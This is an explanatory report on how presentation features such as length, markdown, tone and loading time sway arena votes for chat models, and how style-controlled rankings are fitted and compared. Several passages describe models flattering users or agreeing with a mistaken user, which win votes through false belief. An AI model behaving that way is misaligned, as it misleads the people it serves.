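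Some arena votes may reflect only taste. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies often differed little, but voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues consider these choices largely arbitrary, but they could also reflect a real preference for one tone, because a greeting leaves little else to judge. Showing voters the same pair twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

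How much people's tastes differ is hard to measure. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chat models separately for each of the 115 people in a public Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each person's ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores but 0.04 with a Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that overall rankings fail to reflect most people's preferences.

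Much of this disagreement could be noise. The study covers 20 models, and the average person entered 59 different prompts, so each model appeared in only about six of that person's votes. A model that a person prefers half the time could easily win one to five of those six. Even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their personal rankings would differ a good deal from one another and from the overall ranking.

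The gap between the two methods supports the same conclusion. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it can also give extreme scores to a model that happened to win or lose every time. It would help to split each person's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If the two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the overall ranking, the study has mostly measured chance.

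The personal rankings also reflect both people's tastes and what they ask about, since someone who asks about code may prefer a different model from someone who asks for poems. The researchers related the rankings to the topics and writing style of people's prompts, not to the style of the answers, so the study gives little direct evidence about tastes in presentation.

If people disagree about warmth or emoji, the simplest solution is to let each of them choose. ChatGPT has settings for both, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A developer that offers such settings has less reason to build an average taste into a reward model and so apply it to everyone.

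### Side effects of asking for a style

Asking a model for one style can change other qualities of its answer. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, told three chat models to be, for example, "concise", "polite" or "engaging", and compared each answer with one written without a style instruction. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then judged which answer showed more of each of twelve qualities.

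Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Telling models to be efficient also shortened answers but lowered win rates less, to 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness. In everyday conversation, telling Qwen3 to be engaging cut its win rate on impartiality to 30.4%. Asking for a livelier tone may therefore also produce a more one-sided answer.

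Asking for both conciseness and expertise didn't remove the trade-off between them. With both instructions, Llama 3's win rate on expertise rose from 28.1% to 70.9%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81.2% to 48.2%. Its answers were no more concise than those written without any instruction. Adjusting the model's activations towards expertise had a similar effect.

A model judged all the answers, so its biases may partly explain these results. Many LLM judges favour longer answers, and this one may have scored length as expertise. People might rate short answers more favourably, as they did when Bharadwaj and colleagues held content fixed. The short answers may also have left out details an expert would mention. Showing whether readers lose anything would require giving them the comprehension test on both versions.

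### Preferences once the reader knows which answer is correct

A presentation feature misleads when people prefer it because it gives them a false belief about the content. A reader may take length for thoroughness, technical terms for knowledge, or a confident tone for accuracy. If readers still prefer the feature after learning the truth about the content, their preference must have another source.

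Suppose a tester pairs a plain answer with a well-formatted one and shows half the voters a note confirming that both are correct and make the same claims. If the formatted answer wins 60% of votes without the note and 56% with it, four of its ten points above an even split came from voters who thought it was more accurate or complete. The remaining six points reflect usefulness or taste, which the comprehension and repeated-choice tests can separate.

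The tester can then pair a plain right answer with a formatted wrong one. If 45% of voters choose the wrong answer, but only 8% do when a note identifies the right one, most of the wrong answer's votes came from people who hadn't noticed the error. The score should not count those votes in favour of formatting. Separate groups work better than asking the same people twice, because someone who has just voted for a wrong answer may defend the choice or switch out of embarrassment. Even then, some people will pick the marked answer because they think the experimenter expects it. The first comparison avoids that pressure because both answers are correct, so it gives a better estimate of how much of the preference for formatting comes from misled voters.

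Comparing raters with different levels of expertise is a rough natural version of this test. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while experts, who were better placed to see the errors, rated the short correct answers higher.

Many questions, such as requests for advice or an essay, have no answer key, but a tester can still say that two versions make the same claims if someone has checked. Unlike most presentation features, expressed confidence is partly substance, so a score should reward its calibration.

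Flattery fails this test in most cases. A reader may like being told that their question is brilliant, but the pleasure usually depends on believing it. Agreeing with a user who is wrong is similar.

### What OpenAI wants from its models' style

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version had a section on appropriate style. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that section gave default guidance on formatting, including bullet points and short code snippets, with the aim of "clarity and usability". That aim is close to the comprehension standard.

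OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance on 29 October 2026. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Some defaults, such as approaching questions objectively, remain stronger. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

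In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new Model Spec also asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. But the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a developer who is sure that users would reject emoji on reflection should still ask them before removing emoji from a reward model.

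Mowshowitz objects that some of the guidance OpenAI retired, such as the sections on loving humanity and being curious, concerned character rather than style. Someone who wants to remove style from a score faces the same difficulty in deciding what to remove, since kindness to a distressed user might count as tone or as part of the help.

OpenAI's product changes are more specific than its principles. Its release notes for May 2026 describe an update with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". An update in March reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". On the day OpenAI published the new Model Spec, it also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

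Long answers and lists tend to win arena votes, so some of these changes could lower a model's raw arena score. OpenAI may have found that daily users tire of features that win one-off comparisons. In its notes, OpenAI credits user feedback for another March update, to the model's tone and conversational flow, but doesn't describe any experiments.

### Remove it, keep it, adapt to the prompt or publish both

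Removing all measured style effects prevents developers from raising a score just by adding bold type. It suits comparisons of what models know, and it doesn't require judging each feature separately. But it also removes credit for headings that help readers and for some of the substance, because fuller answers are often longer.

A raw score, with style left in, is the best guide to which model users will prefer when a company plans to deploy the model unchanged to people much like the voters. The same score is risky as a training target. Training can turn voters' mild preference for a feature into a very strong habit, so a policy may use the feature far more than voters liked.

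The prompt is the most precise guide to which features should count. If a user asks for a table, supplying one is part of answering the question and should earn full credit. In other cases the type of task can be a guide, since style affects votes differently across tasks. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the types of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking changes. About 30% of the prompts in their Arena data concern software development, so an overall ranking reflects programmers' needs more than most people's. Ten practitioners tried the tool, which is enough to show how people might use it but not whether it helps them choose better models. Rankings for narrower groups of prompts are also less certain because they use fewer votes, and they depend on classifying the prompts correctly.

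*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This takes little extra work and lets readers see which models depend heavily on presentation. Readers still have to choose between the two rankings, and a developer can advertise whichever one favors its model. A leaderboard also needs a default view, which most visitors will probably treat as the real ranking. In training, the policy needs a single objective, so the developer has to make the choice.

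Evaluators can use test results to compute a score between the raw and fully adjusted ones. Suppose presentation gives a model an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds. Tests show that 0.15 comes from headings that improve comprehension, 0.1 from a warm tone that readers keep choosing, and 0.15 from confident wording that loses its appeal when readers know which answer is correct. Against an otherwise equal model, the raw win rate is 60%. Counting the headings and the warmth gives 56%, counting only the headings gives 54%, and full style control gives 50%. A leaderboard could reasonably publish any of the last three as its adjusted score if it explained which features it counted.

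A developer without test results needs defaults, and the evidence so far supports these:

| Feature | Default treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A format that the prompt asks for | Count it in full | Following the request is part of the answer |
| Headings, lists and bold type | Count them up to a limit | They help readers find the main points, but training can push them to excess |
| Length | Count needed explanation and remove the effect of padding | Extra steps can help readers, while people mostly preferred the shorter of two versions of the same answer |
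| Warmth, humour and emoji | Leave them out of the shared score and offer a setting | Tastes may differ, and each reader can choose |
| Jargon | Remove its effect unless the prompt calls for technical language | People rarely chose it when the content was the same |
| Expressed confidence | Score it against accuracy | A truthful hedge tells readers when to check |
| Flattery and agreement with a mistaken user | Remove their effect | Their appeal usually depends on a false belief |

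## Fitting a style-controlled ranking

To remove the estimated effect of presentation features from a set of votes, an evaluator chooses the features that should not count, measures them in the text the voters saw, and converts the measurements into normalised differences. The evaluator then adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry regression, fits it, and computes intervals for the scores. Statisticians have long added such terms, for example to allow for home advantage in sport. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) also mentions the judge's emotional state and the order in which the judge sees the items.

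### Choosing and measuring the features

Evaluators tend to pick features that a program can count, because it has to measure each one in every answer. The usual four are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. Some arenas add others, such as loading time in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

The counts should cover only visible text that the two competing models wrote. On Arena, visitors can continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, and both receive the winning answer as context, according to LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called. If one new answer has 600 tokens and the other 300, the first is twice as long. If the program also counts 900 tokens of earlier conversation on each side, the totals are 1,500 and 1,200, and the first appears only 25% longer. The program should also skip code blocks when it counts headers,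 because a line that starts with # is a comment in many programming languages.

### Normalising the differences

An answer of 520 tokens is about as long as one of 500, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. For this reason, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the sum:

z = (A − B) / (A + B)

Dubois and colleagues instead divide the difference by its standard deviation across the benchmark. They then apply the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1:

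z = tanh((A − B) / standard deviation of (A − B))

The two formulas can give quite different values for the same pair of answers. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 300 tokens.

| Tokens in A and B | (A − B)/(A + B) | tanh formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 600 and 300 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 1,200 and 300 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the ratio formula, doubling the length always counts for 0.33, whether that means 20 more tokens or 300 more. The tanh formula depends on the absolute gap and treats very large gaps as nearly equal. Neither is inherently correct, so an analyst can fit both and see which better predicts votes left out of the fit.

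The ratio works less well for markdown. If neither answer has a header, the ratio is 0/0 and the analyst has to set it to zero. If only one answer has headers, the ratio is 1 whether it has one header or twenty.

Li and colleagues normalise the ratios once more so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. *RSI Arena* and *What Wins a Vote?* standardise their features, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. Rescaling a feature changes its coefficient but not the model scores, unless the fit penalises large coefficients.

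### Adding the differences to the regression

Each vote becomes one row of data. The row X has one column per chat model, with 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The row Z holds the style differences, left minus right. The outcome Y is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if the right one does. The predicted chance that the left model wins is

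p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Xβ + Zγ))

where β contains the model coefficients and γ the style coefficients. The fit chooses both to minimise the average over all votes of

−Y ln p − (1 − Y) ln(1 − p)

Li and colleagues introduced this method on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. Without Z, it is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The formula does not handle ties, so *What Wins a Vote?* uses only decisive votes. Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each side.

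The analyst also has to fix the scale's zero point. *What Wins a Vote?* sets the average rating to 1,000, while LMArena's 2025 analysis fixes one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. An anchored model has the same rating with and without style control, however wordy its answers are. Changes in the gaps between models are therefore a better measure of style control's effect than the change in a single model's rating.

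### A fit with 400 votes

Suppose 400 votes compare models A and B. In 200 of them, A's normalised length advantage is 0.5 and A wins 120. In the other 200, the answers are equally long and A wins 100. Altogether A wins 220 votes, or 55%. The raw log-odds are ln(220/180) = 0.20, which puts A about 35 points ahead.

With style control, the unknowns are the gap a − b and the length coefficient γ, and each group of votes gives one equation:

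equal lengths: a − b = ln(100/100) = 0

A longer: a − b + 0.5γ = ln(120/80) = 0.405

The gap is therefore zero, and γ is 0.405/0.5, or about 0.81. A's whole lead came from the votes in which it wrote more.

A's length advantage averaged 0.25 over the 400 votes. Multiplying that by the style coefficient of 0.81 gives 0.20, the same as A's raw lead. As a rule of thumb for larger arenas, style control lowers a model's score by roughly the style coefficient times the model's average style difference from its opponents. Style control doesn't always remove the lead. If A had won 110 of the equal-length votes, its lead would have been about 53 points without style control and 35 with it.

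The calculation needs some variation in A's length advantage. If it had been 0.5 in all 400 votes and A had won 60% of them, a gap of 0.405 with no length effect would fit as well as no gap and a length coefficient of 0.81. An arena with many models avoids this problem by fitting one length coefficient to the votes on all models, including those whose relative length varies more. But this assumes that extra length wins votes at the same rate for every model.

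### Intervals and ranks

For a win record, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/wins + 1/losses). The raw lead in the example has a standard error of 0.10, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 69 points. The style-controlled gap has a standard error of 0.14 and an interval from −48 to 48 points. This interval is wider because only the 200 equal-length votes provide information about the gap. The length coefficient is estimated even less precisely, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.60.

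With many models, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which refits the ranking many times on votes drawn at random, with repeats, from the original set and measures how much the scores vary. Arena computed its intervals this way until July 2025. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives closely matching intervals from a single fit, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

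Both methods can give intervals that are too narrow if they treat votes as independent, because a visitor who likes bullet points may cast many similar votes. In Arena's public dataset of 140,000 votes, about 30% come after the first vote in their session, and one session has 118 votes. The dataset includes a session identifier, so an outside analyst can resample whole sessions instead of single votes.

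Individual style coefficients are less certain than they look when the features are correlated. *RSI Arena* fitted the usual four features separately to each of two stages of voting. Between the first fit and the second, the coefficient for length went from 0.169 to 0.394, while the coefficient for bold text went from 0.223 to −0.007. The two coefficients add up to about 0.39 in both stages. Long answers often contain more bold text, so the votes may have been enough to estimate the combined effect fairly reliably, but not how much each feature contributed.

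When scores are turned into ranks, a common rule treats two models as tied if their intervals overlap, but this can hide a real difference. *Arena-Rank*, the page for LMArena's open ranking software, shows sample output from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,098 (interval 1,082 to 1,114), and OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086). The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the interval for the 18-point difference is about 1 to 36, which excludes zero.

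*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) computes intervals for differences like this one between all pairs of models, and makes the intervals wide enough to hold simultaneously. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst possible rank is just above the models that are clearly worse. Because simultaneous intervals are wider, a lead as narrow as the one over o3 would probably no longer be clear.

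### What changed on Chatbot Arena in 2024

The August 2024 post first appeared on the site of LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. It gives the coefficients with all four features in the regression and with only some of them:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
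| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length had the largest effect. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 43 rating points, and one with one standard deviation more list formatting gained about 5. Leaving length out more than tripled the coefficient for lists, probably because longer answers contain more lists, so the list coefficient picked up part of the effect of length.

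Five models had shared sixth place in the overall ranking. Style control separated them:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

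The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with much larger ones and fell the furthest of the five. The changes were similar in the Arena's hard-prompt category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The post also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own table the model stays sixth overall and rises only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

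Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for markdown than from the control for length, even though length has the largest coefficient. This may be because, by the rule of thumb, a model's shift depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from its opponents' style. A model that used much less markdown than the others could therefore shift a lot even if the coefficient was small. The markdown coefficients were also larger when length was not controlled for, because they included some of the effect of length.

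### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues had published their correction some months earlier, and the Arena's method adapts it. In AlpacaEval, the LLM judge gives the probability that it prefers the answer of the evaluated model m to that of the baseline b. The regression predicts this probability from three terms:

P(m preferred to b) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d_x )

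where logistic(u) is 1/(1 + e^−u). The θ terms are the strengths of the two models, φ_m is the length coefficient for model m, and d_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. The ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently, since the baseline may be much better at code, say, than at other tasks.

The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted win probability over all 805 instructions, with the length term set to zero. Like an ordinary win rate, it gives a model exactly 50% against itself, and if m wins 40% against b, then b wins 60% against m. Dividing the win rate by answer length would generally break both properties.

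A joint regression over all the models first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. A separate regression for each model then estimates its strength, its length coefficient and its response to difficulty. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore leaves earlier scores unchanged, whereas every refit on the Arena can change every model's score.

The separate length coefficients let a developer cheat by keeping good answers at about the baseline's length and cutting all the others to a few characters. The cut answers lose and are all very short, so the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts a good win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on the size of φ_m, so that the fit attributes losses to the model's strength before attributing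 them to length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated. Since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw rate, a public leaderboard would also need to check for truncated answers.

They also tested whether a model could raise its win rate by writing more. Besides the instruction to be concise, they gave each model one to answer in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its standard answers. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one:

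| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Length control reduced the normalised spread between the three prompts from 25% to 10% across the models. It worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose detailed answers still matched GPT-4's standard answers. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, if the extra detail was useful.

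The changes to the leaderboard were large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about 56% as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model from Snorkel fell eight places. It gave the best of 16 sampled answers and wrote about 28% more than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. The Arena had no style control at the time, so the better agreement suggests that the automatic judge favoured length more than human voters did. This doesn't show that the corrected scores measure substance.

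Dubois and colleagues also compared two simpler corrections. One computes a model's win rate separately for instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's and for those where it was shorter, then averages the two. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.95, but cheating by truncation raised its win rate by 40.8 points, against 8.5 for the regression. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96 and was the hardest to cheat, with a gain of 3.6 points, but it was more sensitive than the regression to the verbosity prompts, with a spread of 15%.

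### Arena's current practice

The Arena's ranking code is now public. LMArena says its Arena-Rank package produces all the site's leaderboards, and that the style-controlled ones use a Bradley-Terry model extended to include additional features. The package comes with an example notebook for style control, and the 140,000-vote dataset includes the token and markdown counts, so outsiders can fit the ranking with different features or a different normalisation.

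Before fitting, Arena discards votes on surplus copies of the most common prompts (about 10% of votes) and votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering (under 4%). It strengthened these filters in July 2025. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Even against opponents of known strength, 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

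The fit also gives less weight to votes from the kinds of battle that occur most often. Some models do better against particular opponents than their overall strength suggests, so without the weights a model's score would depend on which opponents it met most often. The weights would hardly matter if the Bradley-Terry model described voters exactly. They also make the intervals wider and produce more ties.

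In May 2026 Arena added two features unrelated to style, `is_direct_battle` and `same_org_indicator`. It had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that in these battles the model on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same organisation as the model in the earlier turns. The new features' coefficients absorb these two advantages.

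The second correction probably matters more for the ranking. If Arena assigns sides at random, the left-hand advantage helps and hurts each model about equally often. The same-organisation advantage doesn't cancel out, because a company whose models are popular in direct chat would gain from it more often. LMArena's 2025 analysis found a related pattern, in which the performance of Gemini models dropped less in later rounds when another Gemini model had written the preceding answer. Results for GPT models were mixed.

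Whether Arena controls for style by default depends on the leaderboard. When Arena released its ranking history, it explained that the text, vision, search and document leaderboards each have a ranking with style control and one without. The code, image and video leaderboards in that release have only one ranking.

| Leaderboard | Rankings published | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Text | With and without style control | With style control since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* |
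| Search | With and without | Without, since 26 August 2025 |
| Vision, document | With and without | Not stated in Arena's changelog |
| Code, image, video | One | Not applicable |

The changelog begins in July 2025, after the change to the text leaderboard. In andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that the style-controlled text data lacked a model in the site's top ten, and Arena's staff corrected the data. This is weak evidence for the account in *RSI Arena*.

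Arena removed style control from its default search ranking because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study those effects first. Its changelog lists no reversal through October 2026. Comparing a model's default text and search ranks therefore means comparing a score that controls for style with one that does not.

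## What style-controlled rankings show and whether they are more accurate

Style control usually leaves the overall ranking much the same but moves some models a long way. It is harder to tell whether the new positions are more accurate, because nobody has a ranking of the true quality of chatbot answers to check them against.

### How far models move

Scale AI ranks models by votes from users of its chat application. While talking to one model, users occasionally see a second model's answer beside the first and vote on which is better. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of decided votes. These are raw figures, so part of the gap may come from better models writing more.

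Scale controls for differences in length, number of markdown elements and loading time. These are some of the ranks from September 2025, with each control applied alone and with all three together. Models share a rank when the votes can't clearly separate them.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
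| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models often write long answers, and the length control lowered them the most. OpenAI's o3 ended at its original rank because the adjustments cancelled out. It often returned plain text, so the markdown control raised it to fifth, while the other two controls lowered it.

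Rankings based on clinicians' votes changed less under style control. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared two anonymous answers. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, and the researchers concluded that the ranking was stable. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and fell from first to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but stayed near the bottom. Because the ratings ranged from about 800 to 1,140, a shift of 50 points hardly lowers the correlation.

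The French arena Compar:IA shows the same pattern with far more data. *What Wins a Vote?* covers 137,113 decisive votes on 116 models. Ratings adjusted for bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji had a correlation of 0.985 with the raw ones. But after adjustment, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. In a ranking of 116 models, a small change in score can move a model many places. The raw and adjusted ratings predicted different winners for 5.3% of the votes.

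The changes were larger on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses a different set of votes and also controls for length. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and first with it. A high correlation between two rankings therefore offers little reassurance to someone choosing between particular models.

### Tone and loading time

Arena extended style control to tone in 2025. Its researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and they also counted emoji. When they added both to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

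Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 100 rating points before adjusting for which models wrote them. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers say very negative answers likely did well because some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases, controlling for tone takes credit away from a model for doing what the user asked.

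Controlling for loading time has a similar problem. Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and the company suggests that they associate a wait with more careful thought. The users might be right, since models that reason before replying are slower. In direct comparisons between Claude models with and without extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, though most prompts were easier and showed little difference. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some of the credit for better answers to hard questions. This adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh.

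### Style effects in different settings

Style control normally fits one coefficient per feature across all votes, but the Compar:IA data suggest that the effects vary by task. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning when users asked for advice, 26.7% higher odds when they asked for an explanation, and 11.8% lower odds when they asked for a translation, though the interval for translations includes zero. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for coding prompts and 6.1% lower odds for writing prompts, but their effect over all votes was close to zero. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and could not classify about a third of them.

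Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one exchange, and 7.4% higher odds after two or more. In a regression that included more features, the association with response length fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%. Perhaps bold text matters most when voters have little else to judge a model by. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ in what they ask or how closely they read.

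The usual style controls omit citations, which web search adds to answers. *Search Arena* reports that votes rose with the number of sources an answer cited. In a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, its researchers checked whether each source supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations had almost as large a coefficient (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). A control that only counts citations would treat both alike, even though a supporting source is part of an answer's substance.

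Differences like these may be why Arena dropped style control from its default search ranking in August 2025, though Arena didn't say in its changelog which differences it found.

*SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, reduces style differences before the vote by converting every answer to a standard format with citations. Its length coefficient was 0.141, compared with about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. The common format may not be the only cause of the lower coefficient, because the questions also differ between these sites. Like style control, a common format gives a model no credit for a helpful layout.

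### Features that occur together

As on Chatbot Arena in 2024, the estimated effect of a formatting feature depends on what else is in the regression. This table gives the increase in the odds of winning, in the Compar:IA votes, for one standard deviation more of each feature:

| Feature | Fitted alone | With all five formatting features | With length and language features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
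| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The separate fits count the features' shared effect several times. For an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features, multiplying the separate estimates gives estimated odds of winning 2.07 times as high, while the joint regression gives 1.44 times.

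Full style control removes the entire effect of style, so it needs only an estimate of the total. But an evaluator who wants to give credit for headings and remove the effect of decoration needs a reliable estimate for each feature. Experiments that compare responses with the same content but different styles are a better source for those estimates.

The MedArena estimates, which come from a small sample, may have the same problem. The coefficient was 0.631 for bold text and −0.399 for lists. Clinicians may actually dislike lists, but if the models often began list items with a bold phrase, the regression could have split one modest effect into a large positive coefficient and a negative one.

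Wu and colleagues also found no significant effect of length after controlling for the other features, and suggest that length adds little to perceived quality. But the interval for its coefficient ran from −0.073 to 0.322, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one on Chatbot Arena. About a third of the 153 clinicians' comments on their choices praised depth and detail, so length is probably partly a measure of content.

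The choice of features also affects the ranking. In the full Compar:IA regression, varied vocabulary had the largest positive effect, with 16.8% higher odds of being preferred. This measure is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, so it hardly depends on total length. Technical terms and specific names also raise it, so it may reflect substance as well as style. With these additional controls, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their raw rank. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, compared with 19 under formatting control.

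### Agreement with outside benchmarks

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests that don't involve preferences. The Compar:IA researchers checked this on seven benchmarks, using only models whose exact version appeared in both the ranking and the benchmark results. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting control | Formatting, length and language control |
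|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
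| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered all seven correlations, but this is weaker evidence against the control than it looks. The 95% interval for every change includes zero, and the seven tests aren't independent because the benchmarks share models and rely on the same votes. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest among the live examples, are also missing because they have no match in the Epoch index.

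Even a clear fall in agreement with a benchmark would not prove that style control had removed real quality. Suppose one model is better at mathematics than another and also uses more bold text. Voters asking everyday questions don't notice the difference in mathematics, but they like the bold text. The raw ranking agrees with FrontierMath by putting the model that is better at mathematics first, but only because of the bold text. Style control gives the two models equal ratings, so the agreement disappears even though style control has correctly removed an effect of presentation. This could be happening on Compar:IA, where models that format more tend to have higher raw ratings.

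The benchmarks also cover different tasks from the votes. About a third of the votes were on requests for explanations, and only about 1% were on mathematics. A ranking could measure the substance of everyday answers well and still agree poorly with a test of hard mathematics.

Dubois and colleagues found closer agreement with Chatbot Arena after controlling for length, which seems to suggest that length control makes rankings more accurate. But Arena voters respond to length too, and the researchers treat the Arena only as a "silver standard", noting that internet users may focus on surface features.

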